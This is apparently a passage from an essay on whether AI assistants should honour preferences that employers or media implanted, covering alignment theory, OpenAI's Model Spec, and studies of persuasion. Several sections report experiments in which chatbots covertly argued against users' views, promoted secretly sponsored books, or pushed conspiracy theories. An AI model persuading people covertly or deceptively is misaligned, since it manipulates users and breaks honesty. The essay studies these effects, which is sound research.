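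In the stronger sense, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour, the parties must justify each rule to everyone affected on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. This gives the workers more protection. A company that wanted assistants to hide union news would need a reason that its workers could accept, and its preference that they not organise would not be enough. The rule would fail even if the workers raised no objection, because the test is whether they could reasonably reject it. But when the workers are content, an outsider has to judge what would be reasonable for them, and may be as wrong about them as any other expert.

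Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that where fair agreement is out of reach, developers could follow rules that the parties would agree to in a hypothetical negotiation. They also say that people can run separate assistants with different rules where a system barely affects anyone else. They concede that when a system seriously affects others, failure to agree could let some operators exploit everyone else. They add that fair negotiation requires political and economic institutions that make free agreement possible. This condition is sensible, but the company town does not meet it, so the workers would need to weaken the company's control over them before they could rely on the negotiation to protect them.

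### Three ways of choosing principles

Gabriel reaches a similar position from political philosophy. He thinks AI should follow moral principles, which can combine respect for a person's instructions with limits on what an AI may do to that person or others. Even if someone discovered the true moral theory, other reasonable people would not be persuaded, and building it into AI would impose it on them. So he looks for a fair way to choose principles and considers three options.

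One approach is to find principles that people already share, perhaps for different reasons. A Muslim, a Marxist and a libertarian might all oppose torture. Gabriel thinks human rights are a promising basis for such agreement worldwide. He does not want to rely only on what each society accepts, because some widely accepted practices are oppressive, and because governing a territory does not in itself give anyone the right to decide how people there use AI. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes the right to join a trade union, so a local consensus against unions would not settle the matter. But a right to join does not obviously include a right to receive invitations. Gabriel also admits that it is unclear how rules written mainly for states apply to machines.

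His own evidence shows how easily powerful actors can shape an apparent consensus. He cites a 2019 survey by Jobin and colleagues of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, which found convergence on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. Private companies had written the largest share, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented. The guidelines also differed a great deal over what the principles meant, so a company and a union could both endorse "fairness" and still disagree about what it requires.

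Another way to agree on norms is John Rawls's veil of ignorance, where people choose rules without knowing their own position in society or their moral beliefs. Gabriel suggests that they would want AI to be safe and open to human control, and might require it to benefit the worst-off most. In the company town, people behind the veil would not know whether they were the manager, an organiser or a worker, so they would have little reason to let the manager's assistant hide things from the workers.

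The veil also removes the moral beliefs that a newspaper has instilled, which makes it a better answer to implanted preferences than an ordinary negotiation. But it is a thought experiment, and real people have to work out what people behind the veil would choose. To do that, they would still rely on general beliefs about how economies work. If they all believed the newspaper's claim that unions close factories, they might conclude that unions harm the worst-off.

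The last way is to combine people's views, either by adding them up continuously or by having people debate and vote. Gabriel is sceptical of adding them up, because individual preferences are often inconsistent, and Kenneth Arrow and others have proved that every method of ranking outcomes from individual rankings breaks some mild condition of fairness. Voting has the same theoretical problems, but it can give rules a legitimacy they would lack if experts had just judged them correct. A vote in the company town would count the newspaper's influence once for every voter it had swayed.

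Gabriel says these methods can be combined, and their weaknesses are different enough for this to help. Rights could set limits that no local majority may remove, and the veil of ignorance could expose rules that suit only the people who proposed them. Combining the methods doesn't guarantee that the people in charge will apply them honestly. Gabriel also wants any procedure to allow for the possibility that nearly everyone is making a moral mistake, as societies have before. That is a reason to keep the rules easy to change.

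### Full-stack alignment

*Full-Stack Alignment*, which Gabriel and Zhi-Xuan both co-wrote, extends these ideas from AI systems to the institutions that use them. Edelman and colleagues argue that an AI can do exactly what its operator intends and still cause harm, because the operator's goals conflict with other people's. In their example, a user's desire for meaningful connection becomes an engagement score in a recommender system, then a daily user count for the company, then quarterly revenue for its investors. Each level responds to its own measure, and the original desire is lost. They would therefore align institutions along with AI, which in the company town would mean changing how the plant, the newspaper and the assistant all operate.

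They think this requires "thick" models of value, which represent why people care about something and how it relates to their other concerns. A thick model would restrict what counts as a value, much as grammar restricts what counts as a sentence, but it would not tell people what to value. Addictions, passing fads and political slogans would not count as values.

In one example, Klingefjord and colleagues had a language model interview people about how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. The interviewer explored what people would pay attention to when choosing their words, such as whether the words were kind or supportive. Asking which advice people preferred would have divided them into two camps, and asking for principles might have produced slogans such as "pro-life" and "pro-choice".

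An interview like this might help June more than correcting her facts did. She might say "no unions" because she cares about speaking to her manager for herself and knowing her shifts a week ahead. Her assistant could then decline the union's recruitment emails but tell her that the union had proposed fixed shifts.

The method can also misrepresent people. Klingefjord and colleagues do not count "acquiring wealth" as a value, because they see wealth as only a means to something else. A worker who mainly wants to pay off her mortgage would have to explain what the house means to her before her concern counted.

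The form of a value also doesn't show who instilled it, so self-reliance that June learned from the newspaper would count just as much as self-reliance she worked out for herself. Edelman and colleagues suggest also checking whether a new value improves on an old one by fixing an error or omission. June might decide that she really cares about not letting anyone push her around, and that joining with others is sometimes the best way to prevent it. That could be a real improvement by her own standards, but the interviewer could also have put the idea to her. Edelman and colleagues warn that after long conversations with an AI, it becomes hard to distinguish what people would have said unprompted from suggestions they merely accepted. They direct this warning at methods that record values as plain text, but it applies equally to interviews by a language model.

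They say work on thick models is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. Even if a model were well tested, someone would still have to persuade a company that profits from its workers' opinions to adopt it.

### OpenAI's published rules

Edelman and colleagues also criticize written rules for AI. They mention OpenAI's published rules and Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which a model revises its own answers to fit written principles. If the rule is "be helpful" and a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, a model could reasonably supply them, refuse, or explain the ideas behind them. Anyone with enough influence could also capture such rules by adding a phrase or changing how people interpret one.

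OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives every instruction one of five levels of authority, and higher levels override lower ones:

1. **Root:** OpenAI's fixed rules, which nobody can override in a conversation
2. **System:** rules that OpenAI can vary, for example by product or by the user's age
3. **Developer:** instructions from whoever builds a product on OpenAI's models
4. **User:** instructions from the person using it
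5. **Guideline:** defaults that can give way to context

OpenAI ranks the user's wishes fourth, but it tries to keep root rules few and leaves most other matters to developers and users. It wants to maximise users' autonomy and avoid paternalism, though it protects well-being at the root level in some situations. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec added a root section that discourages language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. OpenAI also rules out using its models for manipulation, undermining human autonomy or "eroding participation in civic processes". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) rejects a future in which a few people control AI or receive most of its benefits.

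If the worker uses ChatGPT on her own account, her request is an ordinary user instruction that none of these limits obviously forbids, so the assistant should decline the invitations for her. If she adds that dues would cost her a day's pay a week, OpenAI's guidance on how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, revised in August 2026, would apply to that figure.

If the plant supplies the assistant through its own software, the plant is the developer and its instructions outrank the worker's. It could tell the assistant to hide all union messages, even from workers who want them. OpenAI's ban on manipulation might forbid this, depending on how OpenAI interprets "manipulation". OpenAI also commits to being open about the important rules behind a model's behaviour, but only in its own consumer products. It encourages other developers and administrators of workplace accounts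 to do the same, but doesn't require it. It gives developers broad latitude because it trusts that those who restrict users too much will lose out in an open market. Competition, which Hayek also relied on, does little to help the worker here because she did not choose her employer's software.

OpenAI is itself a powerful actor, and one stated goal of its rules is to protect its "license to operate" from legal and reputational harm. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, describes an earlier edition as a structure for ranking instructions, plus particular rules about safety and performance. That structure would work just as well with different rules at the top. In OpenAI's defence, it publishes the rules, has revised them partly in response to public input, and admits that its models do not yet fully follow them. Because the rules are public, a worker or a journalist can compare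 the assistant's behaviour with them.

The ranking also applies no matter which party is dominant. In the town where the union controls hiring, the union could supply the assistant and tell it to hide every message sent by the group that campaigns against the union. If a member asked to see those messages, the union's instruction would outrank the member's, which would be a user instruction.

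## Whether governments, firms and chatbots can implant preferences

The four views differ over what an assistant should do for a worker whose employer or union has shaped what she wants. The dispute matters little in practice if nobody can shape her wants. Researchers have looked for such influence in schools, elections, shops and conversations with chatbots, and their results vary greatly. Nazi indoctrination had effects that economists could still detect sixty years later, whereas the average American election campaign barely changes how people vote.

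Few of these studies measured wants, which are revealed by what people would choose, sign or pay for. Some measured beliefs, such as what people think union dues cost, and more measured attitudes, such as whether people think unions do harm. The first step of the argument is about wants, so a study that finds only a changed belief gives indirect evidence for it.

### Textbooks and a Nazi childhood

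Between 2004 and 2010, the Chinese government replaced the politics textbooks in its senior high schools, a few provinces at a time. Cantoni, Chen, Yang and colleagues used this timetable as a natural experiment in *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017). When a province switched, students who started that autumn got the new books, and students one year ahead of them kept the old ones. Elsewhere, both year groups used the same books. The economists compared the gap between year groups across provinces to separate the effect of the books from the effect of growing up in a particular place or year. They surveyed about 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University.

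The government had stated in official documents what it wanted the new books to achieve, so its aims are much clearer than most newspaper owners' would be. The reform often worked as planned. Students who had used the new books had a more favourable view of how China is governed, different views of democracy and more scepticism about free markets. The differences were a fraction of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers are spread, and lasted at least until the students were at university. Evidence that the books also changed behaviour was mixed.

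Chinese students might hide their opinions from a survey, but a general fear of giving the wrong answer should have affected both groups alike, since those who had used the old books answered the same questions at the same university. The new books may also have taught students which answers the government considers correct, and students admitted to Peking University would presumably remember them. Even a sincere answer about free markets partly reflects a belief about how markets work, so the study is better evidence of changed beliefs and attitudes than of changed wants.

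Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi Indoctrination and Anti-Semitic Beliefs in Germany*, found a larger effect that lasted much longer. They used surveys from 1996 and 2006 of about 5,300 people in 264 German towns and cities. They counted someone as a committed antisemite only if that person gave extreme answers to a whole set of questions about Jews. Among people born in the 1930s, who grew up under the Nazi regime, the share of committed antisemites was two to three times as high as in the whole population. This group's average opinion of Jews was also much more negative than that of people born earlier or later.

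By the time of the surveys, these people had lived for at least fifty years in states that condemned Nazism. Preference falsification is an unlikely explanation, because social pressure in Germany in 1996 discouraged people from admitting such opinions. If anything, the true share was higher. Most of the questions were about beliefs and attitudes, though one comes close to measuring a want: how respondents would feel if a Jew married into the family.

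This generation also went through air raids, hunger and defeat, any of which might have embittered them. The best evidence that indoctrination was responsible is that the increase was greatest in districts that had supported antisemitic parties before 1914. There is no obvious reason why air raids would have made children more antisemitic there than elsewhere. The pattern also suggests that indoctrination worked best where parents and neighbours already agreed with it. In the company town, the newspaper's stories about corrupt unions might likewise have had most effect on children whose fathers already complained about the union at dinner.

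### Forty years of communism and eighteen months without censorship

Adults can change too if they live under a system for long enough. In *Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) compared East and West Germans after reunification, using a large household survey from 1997 and 2002 that asked whether the state or private individuals should provide for people who are unemployed, sick or old. The answers are preferences about policy, so they are closer to wants than anything in the Chinese textbook study. East Germans favoured the state more, even after the economists adjusted for income and other economic incentives. The difference was greatest among older people, who had lived under communism longest. It was shrinking, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that it would take one to two generations to disappear.

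Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020), in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, warn against treating Germany's division as a clean experiment. The two regions already differed before the war, and a large part of the East's population left before the Berlin Wall went up. People who disliked state control had more reason to leave, and if they left in greater numbers, the East would look more favourable to the state even if communism had changed nobody's mind.

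It is also unclear whether the regime implanted these preferences. East German children had political lessons at school, but their parents also had guaranteed jobs, and people may come to expect from the state what it has always provided. A woman who thinks the state should support the unemployed because it once supported her sister is reasoning from experience. Forty years of such experience could change a population's preferences without any deception.

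Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, followed about 1,800 university students in Beijing for 18 months and gave a random subset of them free access to the uncensored internet. Nearly half of the students who received only access never used it. Those who did use it spent hardly any time on foreign news.

Chen and Yang also paid some of the students with access to take quizzes about foreign news reports. The quizzes ran for only a few months, but these students kept reading foreign news after the payments stopped. They learned about events that the government had censored, trusted the government less and became more pessimistic about the economy. Their stated plans also changed, and they were more willing to pay for uncensored access. These changes persisted to the end of the study.

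This is one of the few experiments to measure a want directly, because it measured willingness to pay. Students who had shown no interest in foreign news valued it once they had tried it. Years of censorship may have suppressed their curiosity, or they may have been busy and underestimated how useful foreign news would be, as students in uncensored countries often do. The experiment shows that their lack of interest was not fixed, but it does not show that the government caused it. To establish that, researchers would need to compare them with similar students who had grown up without censorship.

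The result suggests that an assistant may not protect the worker just by leaving union invitations in a folder where she can find them. She might never open the folder, just as half of the Beijing students ignored a similar offer. Paying her to read the invitations for a few months might work better, but few people would want an email assistant to do that.

### Campaigns and advertisements

Election campaigns openly spend large sums trying to change what adults want, and researchers can measure their effects much more precisely than those of growing up under the Nazis. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, analysed 49 field experiments, nine of them their own. In a typical experiment, a campaign phones, visits or writes to randomly chosen voters, and researchers compare them with voters it didn't contact. Their best estimate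 was that such contact has zero effect on which candidate Americans choose in a general election. Campaigns that contacted voters long before election day sometimes had an effect when researchers measured opinion immediately, but it faded.

Television advertisements are not much more persuasive. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The Small Effects of Political Advertising*, report 59 experiments in which about 34,000 people watched either advertisements from the 2016 American presidential campaign or an unrelated advertisement. A campaign advertisement changed a candidate's average rating by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The effect varied little with who had paid for the advertisement, who watched it or whether it attacked anyone.

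Firms do little better with products. In *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021) examined 288 consumer brands and found that doubling a brand's television advertising would typically raise its sales by 1% or 2%. For more than 80% of the brands, the last dollar spent on advertising brought in less than it cost. Because the study measured purchases, it bears directly on Galbraith's claim that producers create the wants they satisfy. A firm that sells only 1% or 2% more after doubling its advertising has little control over what people want.

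But all these studies measure the effect of a little more persuasion on people who have already heard a great deal from several sides. An American who receives a call from one party has spent decades hearing from both. An extra cereal advertisement competes with other cereals' advertisements, as Hayek said it would. We can't infer from these results what would happen if one party ran every school and television station for twenty years.

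Kalla and Broockman did find persuasion in primary elections and in votes on ballot measures, where people cannot simply follow a party label. Workers voting on whether to recognise a union have no party label to follow either, so a company might persuade a larger share of them than a presidential campaign could persuade of voters.

Consumers' tastes can also be very durable. In *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow (2012) studied the shopping of about 38,000 American households, including many that had moved between states. When people moved, their purchases soon shifted about 60% of the way from the brands popular in their old state to those popular in the new one. The rest of the gap closed very slowly, and some of it remained decades later. Firms did not necessarily implant these preferences, since parents' shopping and what local shops stock also shape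 them. But the study shows that early surroundings can have a lasting effect on what people want, even in a competitive market.

### Chatbots against expert persuaders

Unlike an advertisement, a chatbot can answer objections and hold thousands of conversations at once. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from four companies in survey experiments with 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

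*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the hardest test so far, comparing AI with people who persuade professionally or competitively. It analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a machine.

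The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and researched them for about eight hours. They moved people 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI moved people 4.6 points more than they did. Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but the AI was still more persuasive. Of the participants who had initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

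The AI's main advantage seems to be the amount of information it can deliver. It averaged 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of claims predicted how far people changed their views better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

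This makes it hard to say whether the AI was implanting anything. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes manipulation from persuasion by whether it involves deception. A participant who changed her mind because of thirty accurate claims learned something. If half the claims were false and she could not tell, someone distorted her judgment, although the two conversations would have felt much the same to her.

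Most of the effect did not last. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to 2,782 of the participants in the policy experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the conversations they could follow up, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Earlier studies checked after only a month. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained. About a third remained in experiments before the 2024 American election, according to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025).

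The 1.9-point effect that remained from a single 14-minute conversation is still larger than the effect of most campaign calls. Nobody knows whether a second and third conversation would increase it or only restore what had faded.

These results all concern attitudes. The best evidence about wants in the same research is an experiment on giving. Hackenburg and colleagues let participants donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a professional fundraiser who had worked for a firm that raised money for the charity. The AI raised 21 pence more per person than a neutral conversation, and the fundraisers raised about 7 pence more. But when the researchers offered people another £1 four and a half months later, they detected no effect of either, so there is no sign that the conversations made people more generous in the long term.

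Actions and opinions may also respond to different things. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite it as finding that effects on attitudes and behaviour can be uncorrelated. They add that information-dense conversations, which change opinions most, are less effective at getting people to act politically. A company might convince its workers that unions are inefficient without changing how many join.

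False beliefs are better understood. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued for or against it. The chatbots could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. But a later correction reversed the increase, and chatbots told to use only accurate information were much worse at promoting the theories. These results are encouraging for Marta, who believes a false figure for dues, but not for June, who has her facts right.

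Chatbots may also be better at making people less sure of their opinions than at making them more sure. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, participants talked to an AI instructed to reinforce or undermine their views on subjects such as housing and immigration. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that they could increase it. Making workers unsure may be enough for a company trying to keep a union out, since workers who are unsure about the union may not vote.

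### Influence that people do not notice

Participants in most of these experiments knew that somebody was arguing with them. Influence could be harder to resist when people are busy doing something else. UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known* describes research published in Science Advances in 2026, in which about 2,500 people wrote about subjects such as the death penalty and fracking with help from an AI that researchers had set to favour one side. The writers' own attitudes moved towards that side, whichever it was, and further than when people read similar suggestions as fixed text. The researchers told some participants about the bias beforehand and others afterwards, but neither made any difference.

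One possible explanation is that people defend what they have written. Someone who accepts a suggested sentence against the death penalty has argued against it in her own essay, and may conclude that she opposes it. Someone who reads a newspaper column against the death penalty can simply disagree. If this explanation is right, an assistant that drafts a worker's emails can influence her in a way that her newspaper can't. But the experiment measured attitudes, and only over a short period.

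Warnings have worked better against chatbots that argue openly. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes experiments in which some participants saw a general warning before talking to a persuasive chatbot and others did not. The warning helped, as the paper's title indicates. In an experiment with 1,500 people, reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling participants that the chatbot was trying to persuade them also reduced its effect. The results may differ because it is easier to be on guard against an opponent's argument than against a suggested ending to one's own sentence. The studies also used different warnings and different subjects, so this is a guess.

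An AI can influence people even when nobody has told it to take a side. In a PNAS Nexus study by Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), 1,912 participants read accounts of historical events, including the Seattle general strike of 1919. Some read summaries that an AI had written without any political instruction, and these had small effects on their opinions. A worker who asks a chatbot for a neutral history of strikes may therefore come away with a slightly different attitude to them. The effects may have been accidental, so they are not evidence that anyone was implanting preferences.

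The evidence on choices comes from shopping. Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, let 2,012 people choose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. People chose the sponsored books nearly three times as often when a chatbot promoted them as they did with ordinary search placement. Because the sponsorship was random, the books' quality cannot explain the difference.

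This is a far larger effect on choice than television advertising has, and the method was deceptive. But the choice of a book is easy to influence when most people have no strong preference among hundreds of titles they have never heard of. The chatbot determined which book a person picked, but it may not have changed what she likes to read. If the book was bad, she would probably have distrusted the next recommendation.

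### Eight weeks with a hidden persuader

Until late 2026, nearly all the evidence on chatbots came from conversations that researchers had paid people to have. Joshua Kalla, who co-wrote the review of campaign contact, then ran an experiment in which people used a chatbot for two months for their own purposes (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026). Kalla randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups. The first used a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second and third used an unmodified chatbot, and the third afterwards had a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

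Eight weeks of hidden persuasion by a chatbot moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a question with two possible answers, these effects equal 1 and 21 percentage points.

The gap matters because nearly everything known about how persuasive chatbots are comes from the second kind of encounter. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot cannot make its users argue with it. Someone who wants a recipe or a cover letter may go for weeks without mentioning tax. The hidden chatbot could argue only when a user brought the subject up, so eight weeks of use may have contained very little persuasion. If so, each hidden argument may have been quite effective, but there were too few of them.

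The writing experiment in Science Advances supports this reading. Its AI also influenced people without arguing openly, but the researchers chose the essay's subject, so every participant was exposed to the bias. The most obvious difference between the two experiments is how often people encountered the hidden influence.

Political campaigns have the same problem. In CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, a partner at a Democratic firm says it sent over 3 million text messages with AI and got over 35,000 conversations, slightly more than one per hundred messages. Simon expects attention to limit AI persuasion more than skill does. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is no evidence of AI persuasion working outside studies, although every campaign and intelligence agency has access to the tools. According to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling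 did not seem to sway*, sponsors spent over $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, mostly for the Republicans, in the American midterm elections of November 2026, and the Democrats won by a landslide. That result is weak evidence, because the Republicans might have done worse without the advertisements and a fake video is very different from a conversation.

Even an effect of one percentage point can decide a close election, and a company whose chatbot has tens of millions of users could reach far more voters than any canvassing firm. Open persuasion may also be easier to impose than Kalla's conclusion implies, because an employer can require its staff to complete a training session with a chatbot, and a school can assign one as homework.

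The experiment also leaves the conditions of the company town almost entirely untested:

- Its participants already had an opinion on the policy, and the chatbot had to argue them out of it. A ten-year-old who asks what a union is has no opinion to defend.
- Eight weeks is a short time compared with a childhood. If the effect grew by 0.034 standard deviations every eight weeks, it would pass that of the open conversation in under two years. It might just as easily stop growing after the first month.
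- Participants could still read whatever they liked and talk to people whose chatbots were not arguing with them. In the company town, the newspaper, the school and the neighbours might all agree with the chatbot.

### Age, duration and rival sources

The studies that found lasting change differ from the others in several ways at once.

| Influence | Who and for how long | Rival sources | Latest result |
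|---|---|---|---|
| Nazi indoctrination | Children, for up to 12 years | Very few | Two to three times as many committed antisemites, at least 50 years later |
| East German communism | All ages, for up to 45 years | Some, including West German television | Still measurable after 12 years; one to two generations to disappear |
| Chinese textbooks | Teenagers, for a few years | Few | A fraction of a standard deviation, at university |
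| American campaign contact | Adults, for minutes | Many | About zero on election day |
| One AI conversation (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Adults, for 14 minutes | Many | 1.9 points out of 100, after 5 to 10 months |
| Hidden chatbot (Kalla) | Adults, for eight weeks | Many | 0.034 standard deviations, at the end |

The age at which people are exposed probably matters, apart from how long the exposure lasts. Germans born before 1930 lived through all twelve years of Nazi propaganda, but in the surveys they were less antisemitic than those born in the 1930s. They had learned something about the world before the regime began to teach them, or at least before it controlled everything they were taught. The American shoppers' loyalty to the brands of their old state also suggests that age matters, although nobody had indoctrinated them.

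The East German results suggest that a government can shape the preferences of adults as well as the young. The oldest East Germans had grown up before communism, yet they differed most from West Germans of the same age. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln's explanation is that the extra years under communism outweighed the advantage of having known another system. The critics' point about who stayed and who left makes this less certain. Still, evidence that adults can resist an influence for eight weeks doesn't show that they could resist it for decades.

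Control over information seems to matter most while people are forming their opinions. Many Germans who were children in the 1930s kept some of the Nazi ideas they had learned, even after hearing such ideas condemned for half a century. The Beijing students changed their views within months once they started reading foreign news. They were young, and their opinions of the government may have depended on particular facts that it had hidden from them. Prejudices depend less on particular facts, so new facts are less likely to remove them.

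No study has varied age, duration and control of information separately, and governments that try to shape people tend to combine all three. The strongest evidence for step one of the argument therefore applies to states, and to firms that control a place much as a state does. That evidence supports claims about attitudes and political preferences more firmly than claims about wants in general. Firms with only an advertising budget, and chatbots that people use when they choose, have so far produced effects that are small or mostly fade.

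The employer in the company town has owned the newspaper and funded the school for a generation, so it belongs nearer the top of the table than the bottom. A researcher could test its influence by comparing workers who went to school in the town with workers who moved there at forty to do the same jobs. If the company has implanted a dislike of unions, the locally schooled workers should dislike them more, and those who later moved away should go on disliking them for years. Even a large difference between the groups wouldn't show whether the company had implanted a particular worker's dislike. Some workers who went to its school would have disliked unions anyway, and others may not have been influenced, just as most Germans born in the 1930s did not become committed antisemites.

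## Whether an AI can tell an implanted preference from a person's own

Even if comparing locally schooled workers with newcomers showed that the company had turned many people against unions, an email assistant would still have to decide what to do for the particular woman who asked it to decline every invitation. It has her instruction and perhaps a few years of her email. AI systems usually interpret such evidence with a single formula.

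### From choices to wants

The formula is Boltzmann rationality, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider too simple for inferring people's preferences accurately. In its simplest form it is

P(a) ∝ exp(βU(a))

Here P(a) is the probability that the worker takes an action a, such as accepting an invitation, U(a) is how much the action is worth to her, and β is how reliably she picks the more valuable action. The function exp raises the number e, about 2.72, to the power in brackets. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so to get actual probabilities one divides by the total for all the actions open to her. If she can only accept or decline, and accepting is worth D more to her than declining, the result is

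P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βD))

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) says this is still the standard model of human choice in training from human feedback. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) applies it to almost anything a person does. Someone who switches off a robot has chosen that over leaving it on, and someone who gives an instruction has chosen it from all the instructions she might have given. Even a neat row of shoes by the door is evidence of what someone wants, because somebody took the trouble to arrange them.

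The system uses Bayes' rule to infer what she wants from her choices. It starts with several guesses about U, each with a probability. After each choice, it multiplies each guess's probability by the probability the formula gives that choice if the guess is right, then rescales the results to add up to one.

The system also needs accurate information about her options. If the company sacks anyone who goes to a union meeting, but the assistant treats attendance as safe, it will wrongly infer that she stays away out of dislike rather than fear. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites research by Freedman and colleagues in which errors about the available options were sometimes catastrophic for the inference.

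### A hundred refusals

The formula does not represent how the worker came to value an action as she does. Her history can affect the prediction only by changing U, so the formula predicts the same behaviour for any two histories that lead to the same U.

Suppose three of the workers who gave the same instruction measure the value of union membership in hours of pay per week. Marta thinks membership would be worth three hours to her before dues, but she believes the newspaper's claim that dues cost eight, so she values joining at −5. Pat knows that dues cost one hour, but she dislikes being represented by others and counts that as a loss of four more, so she also values joining at −5. June knows the true cost too and reaches the same total, but the newspaper instilled in her a dislike worth four hours. If β is 1, each accepts about one invitation in 150. Their inboxes look alike, although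 Marta has a false belief, June has an implanted preference and Pat has neither.

Skalse and Abate describe a more general version of the problem, in which several sets of wants can produce exactly the same behaviour, so observing that behaviour, however much of it there is, won't show an AI which set a person has. Pat and June are harder still to tell apart, because an AI could know exactly how much each of them values joining and still not know where that value came from.

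Suppose an assistant knows that a worker is like either Pat or June. It assigns a probability of 0.7 to the view being her own and 0.3 to the company having implanted it. (All figures in this example are invented.) She then refuses a hundred invitations in a row, which has a probability of about 0.5 under either explanation. Multiplying gives 0.35 for her own view and 0.15 for an implanted one, which rescale to 0.7 and 0.3 again. A thousand refusals would not change these probabilities either.

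The assistant might learn more from whether she keeps the view after reading outside sources. Suppose she reads about unions in newspapers that the company does not own, and that she keeps the view with probability 0.9 if it is her own and 0.5 if the company implanted it.

| What happens | Probability if her own | Probability if implanted | Chance afterwards that it is her own |
|---|---|---|---|
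| She refuses 100 invitations | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| She reads outside sources and keeps her view | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.81 |
| She reads outside sources and drops her view | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.32 |

If she keeps her view, the calculation is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 against 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, so the probability that the view is her own is about 81%. If she drops it, the calculation is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 against 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and the probability is about 32%. Neither result is close to certain, because people sometimes change honestly formed opinions when they learn more, and some implanted opinions survive.

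The result depends heavily on the 0.5 probability that an implanted view survives outside reading. If implanted views survived as often as people's own, the assistant would learn nothing from her reading. If they survived slightly more often, with probability 0.95, the fact that she kept her view would lower the chance that it was her own from 70% to 69%. Implanted views could easily last this well. Many Germans who were children under the Nazis still held antisemitic opinions after fifty years of hearing them condemned.

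June has already read the full record and still dislikes unions, so the original figures would wrongly make the assistant more confident that her dislike was her own. The test works better for Marta. Once she learns that dues cost one hour, joining is worth +2 to her, and she accepts 88% of invitations. Outside reading is therefore useful for separating preferences that depend on a false belief from those that do not, but it does not separate implanted preferences from a person's own.

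### Evidence from outside the inbox

The comparison between locally schooled workers and newcomers could supply the initial 0.3. Suppose 60% of the locally schooled workers oppose the union and 42% of otherwise similar newcomers do. If growing up in the town never made anyone keener on unions, then 18 out of every 60 local opponents, or 30%, oppose the union because they grew up there. That is an upper estimate of the company's influence, since growing up in the town also means having parents and friends from it. The estimate is also the same for every local opponent, so the assistant needs evidence about this worker in particular.

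The best evidence would be what she did before the company could influence her. If she voted against a union in another state at 25 and moved to the town at 40, the company's newspaper did not cause her original view. A worker born in the town has no such earlier period.

Records of the influence can also help. A memo in which the owner tells his editor to bury favourable stories is evidence of his purpose and method, which matter to whether a preference counts as implanted and which the worker's behaviour could not reveal. The memo shows that he tried to sway readers, but not that he swayed the worker. The assistant would also need to know whether her family took the paper, and even regular readers can ignore what they read.

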